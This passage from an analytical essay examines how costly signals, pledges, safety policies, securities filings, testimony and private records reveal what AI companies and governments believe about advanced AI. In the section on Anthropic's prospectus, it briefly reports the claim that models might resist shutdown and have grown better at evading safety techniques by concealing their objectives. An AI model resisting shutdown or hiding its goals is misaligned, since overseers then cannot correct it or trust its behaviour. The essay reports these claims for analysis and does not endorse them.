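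Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his models does not seem to work in every real case. A numerical example in Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), shows how bluffing can survive. A challenger can start a crisis, and gains something worth 10 if the defender gives way. If the defender resists, tough challengers fight and weak ones back down. Starting the crisis costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger would lose by starting it even if the defender gave way at once, so only tough challengers start one, and the defender believes them.

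If starting the crisis costs the weak challenger 7 instead, an easy victory leaves it with a gain of 3, so it may bluff. Suppose that half of all challengers are tough. In equilibrium, one weak challenger in four then bluffs, and a defender who sees a crisis begin raises its estimate that the challenger is tough from 50% to 80%. In Slantchev's model the cost is fixed, so a tough challenger cannot choose a higher one to set itself apart from bluffers. The signal still carries information, and it makes war less likely than if starting a crisis were free.

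Historians have also questioned how often tied hands decide the outcome of a crisis. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports that Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that fear of punishment by an audience played a crucial role in any of them.

Quek argues that Fearon's list of two kinds of cost is incomplete. The two kinds differ in when the actor incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the actor does later. These properties allow four combinations, so Quek added *installment costs* and *reducible costs*. In 2023 CSET gave examples from AI of each of the four kinds.

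| Mechanism | When the actor pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The actor pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Accounting tools that track the use of AI chips in data centres |
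| Reducible costs | At once | The actor recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

The mechanism does not determine the net cost, because a testing facility that catches faults before customers do may pay for itself.

One project can involve several mechanisms. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure at $384 million in total and the upkeep of one base at about $260 million a year. An actor that discounts future costs at 10% a year would value ten yearly payments of $1 billion at about $6.1 billion today, but at only $2.5 billion if it privately planned to stop after three. A company's promise to fund safety research for a decade is therefore weaker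 evidence than its headline figure suggests, unless something prevents the company from cancelling.

Reducible costs can explain why some acts that look cheap are convincing. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but suffers less if it later goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that this report was among the key intelligence Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Preparing hospitals costs little compared with a war, but it has hardly any use unless a war is possible, so its side benefit in the formula is close to zero.

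Most spending on AI is useful to the spender, so it is a poor example of a pure sunk cost. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes this point about armies. A state pays for mobilisation whatever happens, but mobilisation also raises its chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Likewise, a government that has built a national computing centre can continue the race more cheaply than before. The dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* argues similarly against Fearon's conclusion that leaders do better by tying their hands. It finds that spending which also prepares a state for war can be the better choice, partly because it hedges against deterrence failing. An analyst should therefore not assume that anyone meant such spending as a message.

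### How people send and read costly signals

Quek tested how people interpret the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four mechanisms and told them the signal cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". For a reducible cost of 10, for example, X had already incurred the full cost and would recover it if it carried out its threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

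| Type of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

*Results from Quek's experiments.*

A high sunk cost made the threat clearly more credible than a costless one, and a high tied-hands cost did so by a smaller margin. A high installment cost raised credibility by an amount small enough to be due to chance. A low cost did not help with any of these three mechanisms, and ratings dipped slightly, though the dips could also be due to chance. Quek connects the low-cost results with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels.

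The ratings are easier to compare within a row than between rows. All four groups in the first column read about a signal that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenario must have affected the ratings, perhaps because the phrase "if X does NOT fulfill its threat" makes people think about promises even when the penalty is zero.

These experiments tested only how people read signals. In Quek's earlier study, published in 2016, participants played both sides of a bargaining game for real incentives. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since those randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs. Contrary to the theory, receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had sunk costs. Costless threats also worked surprisingly well, deterring 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

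The participants were online volunteers judging invented countries, and intelligence analysts might respond differently, although Quek cites a study in which very senior decision-makers responded to costly signals much as the public did. The participants also knew the exact cost, which people outside an AI company usually don't. Still, the results suggest that conduct can be good evidence of belief even when its audience ignores it, so indifference from investors or foreign governments doesn't show that a company's sacrifice was uninformative.

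### Separating belief from stakes, risk and fear

Even if the analyst knew *c* and *b* exactly, the company's decision to build would show only that *pV* is at least $2 billion. A company that is 10% confident and expects to gain $20 billion if it is right would build. So would one that is 1% confident and expects $200 billion, or one that is 0.2% confident and expects $1 trillion.

Economists meet the same problem when they infer beliefs from bets. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), bets reveal beliefs only if money is worth the same to the bettor in either outcome. Advanced AI could easily break that assumption. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI transforms the economy by 2035, and a buyer thinks this is 50% likely. She also expects an extra dollar to be worth only a tenth as much to her in the transformed economy, because everyone would be rich. She would pay at most about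 9 cents for the ticket, and an observer who read the price as a probability would conclude that she thought the transformation only 9% likely.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) lists insurance, medical decisions and legal judgments among the fields where the value of a payment can depend on the outcome. Choices alone can't separate this effect from belief. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that an observer can replace a person's true probability with any other probability between 0 and 1, rescale how much the person cares about each outcome, and predict the same choices. For example, someone who thinks an outcome 50% likely behaves like someone who thinks it 10% likely but cares five times as much about what happens to them in that outcome and five-ninths as much about what happens to them otherwise.

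People with different attitudes to risk can also take the same action while holding different beliefs. In the data-centre example with *V* at $20 billion, the company gains $18 billion if the belief is true and loses $2 billion if it is false. An executive who weighs gains and losses equally needs to be 10% confident in the belief to go ahead. A cautious executive who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains needs to be 18% confident. A founder whose company is near bankruptcy may weigh further losses only half as heavily as gains, and would need to be just over 5% confident.

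Values affect *V* directly. A developer who counts the lives of everyone on Earth as part of the stakes might delay releasing a model because of a risk it considers very small. Another developer might consider the same risk ten times as likely but release its model anyway because it cares only about its own legal liability. An observer who saw only their conduct would probably conclude, wrongly, that the developer who delayed thought an accident was more likely.

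An actor may also be responding to another actor's belief. Suppose a government does not hold the superweapon belief but thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival does. If the rival does hold it, the government expects a national AI programme to save it $4 billion, because the rival would otherwise threaten it or bargain harder. The programme is then worth a net cost of up to $2 billion, even though the government's own *p* is zero. Two governments could each run such a programme only because each suspects the other of holding the belief.

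Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which studies how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a set of goals and a *planner*, which turns the goals into behavior and includes any biases and false beliefs. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can make any set of goals fit that behavior by choosing a suitable planner.

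Suppose a company keeps its best model to itself. It may fear an accident and be acting sensibly on that fear. It may want only profit and have misjudged its market. Or it may have no current goal in the matter and be following an old internal rule. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the question, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest ones are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by fixed habit. In another, which is about as simple as the sensible explanation, the person wants the opposite of what we think and is consistently terrible at getting it.

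This part of their argument is not a full proof, because it depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable language, and they say that what counts as reasonable is an open problem. They also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and they conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. An analyst of AI companies relies on similar assumptions, such as that a company knows roughly what its data centres cost and does not systematically work against its own aims. These are reasonable, but the analyst should write them down, because a mistake by a company's leaders can look like evidence of an unusual belief.

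### Comparisons that narrow the range

Once the analyst has made such assumptions, comparing several choices can narrow the range of possible beliefs. Comparing one actor's choices at different prices is often most useful. If *V* is $20 billion for each of two similar projects, and a company builds the one with a net cost of $2 billion but declines the one with a net cost of $6 billion, then *p* is between 10% and 30%.

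Changes in belief can be easier to measure than belief itself. Suppose that the highest net cost a company would accept was $2 billion in January and $6 billion in June. If the stakes did not change, its confidence tripled, whether from 10% to 30% or from 0.2% to 0.6%. But the stakes may well have changed, since a rival's new model could alter both *p* and *V*. A price change unrelated to AI, such as a jump in electricity prices, avoids this problem. If a company keeps building after electricity becomes more expensive, while others with similar customers stop, it probably expects a gain that the others do not.

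An analyst can learn about an actor's attitude to risk from how it handles hazards with well-known probabilities. Suppose a company would pay up to $2 million a year to insure against a 1% annual chance of a $100 million fire. It is willing to pay twice the expected loss of $1 million. If it then spends $200 million on security that would prevent a $1 billion theft of model weights, and is equally cautious about theft, the spending suggests that it puts the chance of theft at 10% or more. Ignoring its caution would give a minimum of 20%.

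An analyst can compare how a government treats different countries to find out whether it is acting on its own belief about advanced AI or on fear of a rival's belief. If it refuses to sell chips even to friendly states that show no interest in a race, it is probably not acting out of fear of what the buyers believe. It might still worry that those states would resell the chips, so the analyst would want to know whether it also refuses buyers who accept strict inspections. Every such comparison assumes that something stayed the same, and people who know the actor can often judge that assumption better than people who are good at the arithmetic.

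### When power or intentions may shift

All of this assumes that the actor's incentives will stay similar after the act. Patell and Guest explain why that assumption may not hold for advanced AI. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and they identify two obstacles. The *power-shift problem* is that a signal sent today has to remain credible after the United States has become vastly stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that the people in charge, or their aims, may have changed by then.

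Sunk costs fail to signal restraint during a power shift. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 100 to a restrained government and 500 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive one would also gain 400 by using its advantage later. The restrained government would accept a loss of up to 100 to reassure its rivals, and so would the aggressive one. In Spence's example, honest applicants could send the signal more easily than imitators could, but here the imitator has more to gain from being believed. Installment costs have the same weakness, since both governments must bear them however they behave.

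A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise could work, but in this example it would have to exceed 400. Patell and Guest doubt that public opinion could impose one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. States normally punish each other for broken promises in later dealings, but a state that dominated the world might no longer care about those. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and lose if it broke its commitment. But they say that the sums might be too small, and that governments have little experience with such arrangements.

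The type-shift problem remains even when a signal is completely honest. Suppose that Beijing is 95% sure that the current American government is restrained. It also thinks that a restrained government has a 10% chance of turning aggressive each year, and that an aggressive one will stay aggressive. Beijing is then only 56% confident that Washington will be restrained in five years. Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries may be especially pessimistic about a government that gains unprecedented power.

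Reassurance might still work. Rivals who are unsure what AI will do for the United States may need only enough confidence to make war seem the worse option, and several imperfect measures together might give them that confidence.

A government that puts large sums in escrow to reassure its rivals probably thinks they might attack out of fear. It may or may not share their view of what AI can do. If Washington did this to reassure Beijing, the escrow would be better evidence of what Washington thinks Beijing believes about AI than of what Washington itself believes.

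### When costless words are informative

Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, though they think years of consistent diplomacy would provide some evidence. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) shows how even a single private statement between rivals can be informative.

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Russia then expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, and according to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, it abandoned the idea of declaring war on Austria because of the warning. Germany had given the warning in private and spent nothing on it, so neither tied hands nor sunk costs can explain its effect.

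Trager's explanation is that both governments knew the reply was dangerous, because it might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. A Germany that cared little about Austria-Hungary would not have taken that chance. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of causing a breach, which is a loss of 6 to the sender. If the issue is worth 10 to the sender, the average gain from the warning is 2. If the issue is worth only 4, the average loss is 1. So even though a warning is just words, only a government that cares a good deal about the issue will give it.

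Trager separates this mechanism from costly signalling with an example. If sending a message costs $100 and the receiver learns something from the sender's willingness to pay, the signal is costly. If the message is free but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, the signal is costless, and the receiver's reaction deters lying.

In AI, this gives private statements between governments more weight than a strict reading of the net-cost formula would. Suppose a senior American official privately tells a Chinese counterpart that Washington expects AI to give it a decisive advantage. China might respond by speeding up its own programme, stealing model weights or preparing for war. An official who did not hold the superweapon belief would usually have little reason to risk these reactions. He might still make the statement to frighten China into a treaty, so the analyst has to consider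 what the speaker could gain from being believed as well as what he could lose. A public speech to American voters about winning the AI race is weaker evidence because the speaker also gains applause.

Trager extended the argument in two later articles. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* shows that a state can appear more resolved by demanding more, if both sides would share the benefits of avoiding conflict and a credible high demand might still fail. By analogy, a government that insists on inspecting every large data centre may reveal more concern about AI than one that asks only for a hotline, because it risks getting neither. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* argues that others can believe a state's statements in support of a weaker partner, even when those statements carry no direct penalty, because they affect how the partner behaves. A patron that doesn't mean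 what it says may embolden its partner and end up in a dispute it didn't want.

Fear of a hostile reaction can also keep a determined government quiet. In Trager's model, a state that is ready to fight sometimes hides this so that its opponent will not prepare, which can lead to a war that an honest warning would have prevented. A government that secretly held the superweapon belief would have a similar reason to talk about AI in terms of productivity and jobs. Its silence about military advantage would then be poor evidence that it had none in mind.

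## Statements that carry a penalty if false or broken

Germany's warning to Russia in 1876 was credible because a false warning could have harmed Germany. People who make claims about AI face other penalties, from employees, investors, regulators or judges. An analyst can grade a statement by asking who could punish the speaker, how severely, and for which kind of error. The kind of error is easy to overlook, but if investors can sue a company for hiding a danger and not for exaggerating one, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it from exaggerating.

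| Kind of statement | Who can punish the speaker | Main penalty | Error that brings the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or essay | The public, politicians, customers | Lost reputation or favour | Saying something unpopular, whether true or false |
| Voluntary pledge | Journalists, the officials who asked for it | Embarrassment | Visibly breaking the pledge |
| Published safety policy | Employees, customers, some regulators | Resignations, lost sales, fines | Breaking the policy while it is in force |
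| Securities filing | Buyers of the shares, the regulator | Damages of up to the full price of the shares | False or missing facts that made the shares look better |
| Sworn testimony | Prosecutors | Prison | Saying what the witness does not believe |
| Private record later disclosed in court | Colleagues who relied on it | Lost trust, bad joint decisions | Misleading people on the same side |

The rows are ordered roughly from weaker to stronger evidence of belief. This order is only a starting point, since a vague statement under oath can be less informative than a precise one in an interview.

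### Interviews, essays and pledges

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That is unusually precise, but nobody could prove him wrong or insincere. If humanity survives, an estimate of 10% may still have been reasonable, and outsiders cannot check whether he privately thinks 3%.

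Such statements can still bring penalties, however. Anthropic has told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government procurement, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. It also warned them that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Alarming statements carry these penalties whether or not the speaker believes them. The penalties would deter an insincere speaker only if they outweighed what he gained. The investor Gavin Baker called Amodei sincere but said that his September proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term", according to Olson (2026), *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.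 If Baker is right about the business, Amodei's essays could help him more than they hurt him.

A pledge to a government is more specific than an essay, so outsiders can at least check it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report their models' limitations. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and no way of monitoring whether the companies kept them.

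In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Nine companies scored between 36.7% and 53.3%, and Apple scored 13.3%. The average was 53.3% according to the results section and 54% according to the abstract.

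The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's two averages for this are further apart, at 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The individual company scores fit the lower figure.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company may have good security and prefer not to describe it. High scores are hard to interpret too. Every company reported what its models can do, but such reports also serve as advertising. Fourteen companies got full marks for measures to identify AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned a point for sharing information with the government, which brings less obvious commercial benefit. Both had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

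Wang and colleagues could not tell how the companies would have behaved without the pledge, and they recommend that companies report this in future. This is the main gap for an analyst of beliefs, because a company gives up nothing by keeping a promise to do what it would have done anyway.

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a further accord on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that expects AI to have limited impact could sign it as readily as one that fears AI, because signing pleased the president and refusing might have annoyed him. The signatures are therefore almost no evidence of what the companies believe. It would be stronger evidence if a signatory later published an auditor's report that embarrassed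 it.

### Safety policies and the price of keeping them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, went further than these pledges by specifying safeguards that the company had to have ready before its models reached given levels of danger. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, describes a pause as implicit in this system, because work would have to stop if the safeguards were late. One critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But the original text allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

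In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds in its safety policy with qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The publication Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a complaint that Anthropic removed commitments to plan for pauses without openly admitting it.

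Anthropic had a higher valuation each time it weakened the promise, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company thus loosened the promise as keeping it became more expensive, which suggests that the policy never constrained the company very much. This is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders had stopped fearing the technology, or had never feared it.

Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and values avoiding it at $10 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 trillion. A pause would cost $50 billion. If its rivals carry on, pausing removes only 2% of the danger, worth $20 billion, so the company refuses. If they stop too, half the danger disappears, worth $500 billion, so it accepts. Such a company might promise to pause while it expects others to follow and withdraw the promise when they don't, without changing its mind about the danger. A company that only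 wanted good publicity would withdraw it as well. The two would behave differently if they were well ahead of everyone else and a model failed its safety tests, because the worried company would then have much more reason to stop.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Most of the evidence about a developer's beliefs is therefore in the differences between versions, which an analyst who checks only for breaches will miss.

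In 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most capable models, to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly acknowledge any such change. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast on slowing AI down, cites the clause as an example of how competition keeps each company from slowing first. OpenAI deserves some credit for its candor in announcing the exception in advance, but the clause also removes the promise in the situation where keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice and so reveal the most about what the company believes.

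### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This includes the prospectus, in which the company tells buyers about the business and its risks. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft in June 2026 and published the document on 26 October. Before publication, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

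Of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, 93 deal with risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic writes that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. It also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

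Long lists of risks are normal in such filings, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. SpaceX, which also builds AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That is at most 15% of the document, against 28% for Anthropic. Only the difference needs explaining, and a belief that AI is hazardous is one possible reason. Another is that Anthropic had a lawsuit against the Pentagon to describe.

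### Why a warning is cheap and a fact is not

The main rule is section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. Buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact (roughly, one important to a reasonable investor) or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. The company has no such defence, so it can be liable for an honest mistake.

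Damages depend on how much the buyer lost. Suppose a company sells shares at $100 while hiding a danger. If the shares fall to $60 when investors learn of it, a buyer can claim up to $40 per share. If the company exaggerated the danger instead, and the shares rise to $120 when investors learn the truth, the buyer has lost nothing. People who didn't buy because of the warning have no claim either, because section 11 protects only those who acquired the shares. An exaggerated warning is also a false statement, but hardly anyone can collect damages for it.

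Under these rules, the net-cost formula shows that a company can include a warning with little belief in the danger. Suppose the warning would lower the proceeds of the sale by $10 million, and leaving it out would lead to a $10 billion judgment if the danger materialised. The company then gains by including the warning if it thinks the danger is more than 0.1% likely. If investors skip the risk section, the warning costs nothing and the threshold is close to zero.

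Warnings also give legal protection to the optimistic parts of a document. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields companies from private lawsuits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and add meaningful cautions. It does not cover Anthropic's offering, because the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits it to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and separately excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering unless the SEC provides otherwise.

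A company going public can still use "bespeaks caution", a doctrine developed by judges, to argue that the warnings around a forecast kept it from misleading anyone. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes the doctrine as an important line of defence when the safe harbour is unavailable, and recommends putting cautionary language in any offering document. A company with very high hopes for AI therefore needs many warnings about AI, even if its leaders aren't worried.

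Lying about facts is riskier for a company than lying about plans, because a plaintiff can check an invented contract for computing power, cash balance or training delay against bank statements and internal messages. Plans are harder to check, but a company that claims to have a plan when it has none also misstates a fact. The risk for opinions falls between the two. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong, but an opinion the company does not hold can be. "We believe" in a prospectus therefore deserves more weight than "there is a risk that".

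A warning about future risks can still be false about the past. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders could sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over risk disclosures that left out a security flaw the company had already found. So when Anthropic tells buyers that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, it is making a claim about what has already happened, which its own test results could contradict. That makes the claim better evidence of what its researchers think they have seen than statements about what AI might do.

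The timing weakens all of this slightly. Section 11 applies to the text in force when the registration takes effect, and Anthropic could correct the 26 October version, which still had no share price, before then. Section 12 covers any prospectus or spoken statement used to sell the shares. It lets the seller escape liability by proving that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have found out with reasonable care.

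### Two readings of the same filing

Much of the press treated the filing as startlingly frank. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI blog thezvi, disagreed. In his view, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats controlling its models as mostly an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

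They were comparing the filing with different documents. It is alarming next to a normal prospectus but mild next to Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz is right that the grammar matters. According to Newsbeast, Anthropic attributes the existential warning to researchers and policymakers, and Nolan quotes the company as adding that the concern exists "within our organization". Taken literally, this means that various people are worried and some of them work at Anthropic, which would be true even if every director held the limited-impact belief.

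The prospectus's mild language does not show that the essays are insincere, though. Lawyers would tone down the language whether the company's leaders were terrified or only pretending to be. A prospectus also deals with harm to shareholders. Chakravorti observes that the dangers appear in it as possible harm to Anthropic, so even a disaster for everyone else has to appear as damage to the company's reputation or finances.

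The passages on strategy are more useful. As Mowshowitz reads them, Anthropic plans to have AI build better AI, expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If its leaders privately thought self-improving AI was a fantasy, they would be misdescribing their plans to people who could sue them. This makes the passages fairly good evidence against the limited-impact belief. They don't show whether Anthropic holds the superweapon belief or the general-purpose belief, because "losing" could mean losing customers.

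What Anthropic says about slowing down is also more credible here than in an essay. Shareholders might well sue a company that gave up billions for safety after leading them to expect otherwise. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to disclose any serious intention to slow down alone, but it stated the opposite. This is evidence about its intentions, but a company could have the same intentions and still be badly frightened, as the example of the $50 billion pause showed.

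### Sworn testimony

Under US federal law, a witness who wilfully states under oath something material "which he does not believe to be true" can be imprisoned for up to five years. No other penalty in the table depends so directly on belief. In practice, the law punishes lies about events much more often than lies about opinions. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. To convict him of perjury for that statement, a prosecutor would have had to prove that he did not have this fear.

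Witnesses can also mislead without lying. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead, and that the questioner has to press for a clear one. Testimony is therefore most valuable when a well-prepared opponent asks the questions. A lawyer who has read the witness's email usually gets further than a senator who has only a few minutes. An analyst should look for answers about particular acts, such as whether an executive received a safety report before approving a release, and treat general expressions of hope or fear much like remarks in an interview.

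### Private records

Private records come closest to showing what a company believes. The largest collection of such records about an AI company comes from the dispute between OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded the company, left its board in 2018 and later sued it.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing its work was useful for recruitment in the meantime. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted might let him become a dictator by controlling artificial general intelligence.

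These messages are hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI had no product in 2017 and no share price to support, yet its founders were arguing about who might rule the world with its technology. That is strong evidence against the limited-impact belief and good evidence for something like the superweapon belief, at least for those people at that time. Sutskever's message also shows how a private record can reveal a side benefit, in this case recruitment. That benefit makes OpenAI's early openness weaker evidence of principle.

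The parties to a lawsuit choose to reveal what helps them win. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI published some of the emails, including Sutskever's, to show that Musk had known of its plans and agreed. In January 2026, entries from Brockman's private journal entered the court record, and OpenAI complained that Musk had quoted them out of context. Both sides were looking for evidence about promises and money rather than the power of AI, so their selection probably distorts the picture of the founders' motives more than that of what they expected from the technology. An analyst still cannot know how many dull or sceptical messages were never released.

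People writing privately also want things from their readers. Altman was seeking Musk's support in 2015, and Musk was already worried about Google's AI work, so mentioning Google was a good way to persuade him. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating over control of the company, and the danger of a dictatorship was an argument for limiting Musk's control. They may have meant what they wrote, but the negotiation gave them a reason to choose the most dramatic wording. A journal largely avoids this problem because it has no reader to persuade, but people also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject.

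The messages also date from 2015 to 2017, at least five years before ChatGPT, so they are evidence only of what a few people believed then. Those people have since seen what the technology can do, made fortunes from it and, in Sutskever's case, left to found a competitor. To infer their beliefs in 2026 from these messages, an analyst needs evidence that the beliefs lasted, such as later records in which the same people make expensive decisions for the same reasons.

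## Secrecy and withheld models as evidence

OpenAI became less open, as Sutskever had recommended in 2016, and so did its main American rivals. They now hide how they train their models, guard the weights, and sometimes finish a model without selling it. These practices alone don't show that the companies think they are building something like a weapon, since a paint manufacturer also keeps its formulas secret.

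### Why a company with an ordinary product keeps secrets

A company that spends heavily on experiments to find a better training method gains little if rivals can read about the method and use it the next month. Having its model's weights stolen is worse, because the thief gets the trained model itself.

Rivals can also copy much of a model without stealing anything. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Reasoning traces*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, are especially useful to a copier because they show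 how to reach the answer. A company would therefore want to hide them even if it thought AI no more important than accounting software.

Secrecy also reduces legal risk. A list of training data could help a copyright owner prove that a company had copied their work, and a published trace might contain reasoning that could hurt the company in court.

Anthropic gave both commercial and strategic reasons for its complaint. It said that competitors could acquire its model's abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, that their copies would probably lack its safeguards, and that foreign laboratories could feed those abilities into military and surveillance systems. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Amodei said in October that distillation was no serious commercial threat and that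 he worried far more about dangerous abilities spreading without safeguards. He could say this whether or not he believed it, and a government is more likely to help a company that presents its problem as a threat to national security.

Amodei's position on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, is a little more informative. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a ban on Chinese open models would shield American laboratories, but said Anthropic had never advocated one. A company interested only in sales would have had less reason to distance itself from such a ban. But he also wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, which might burden the same competitors. Critics cited by The Decoder accuse Anthropic of talking down open-weight models to protect its business.

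### The GPT-4 report and disclosure since

OpenAI began publishing less about its models with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which left out GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI gave "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons, but did not say how much each one mattered.

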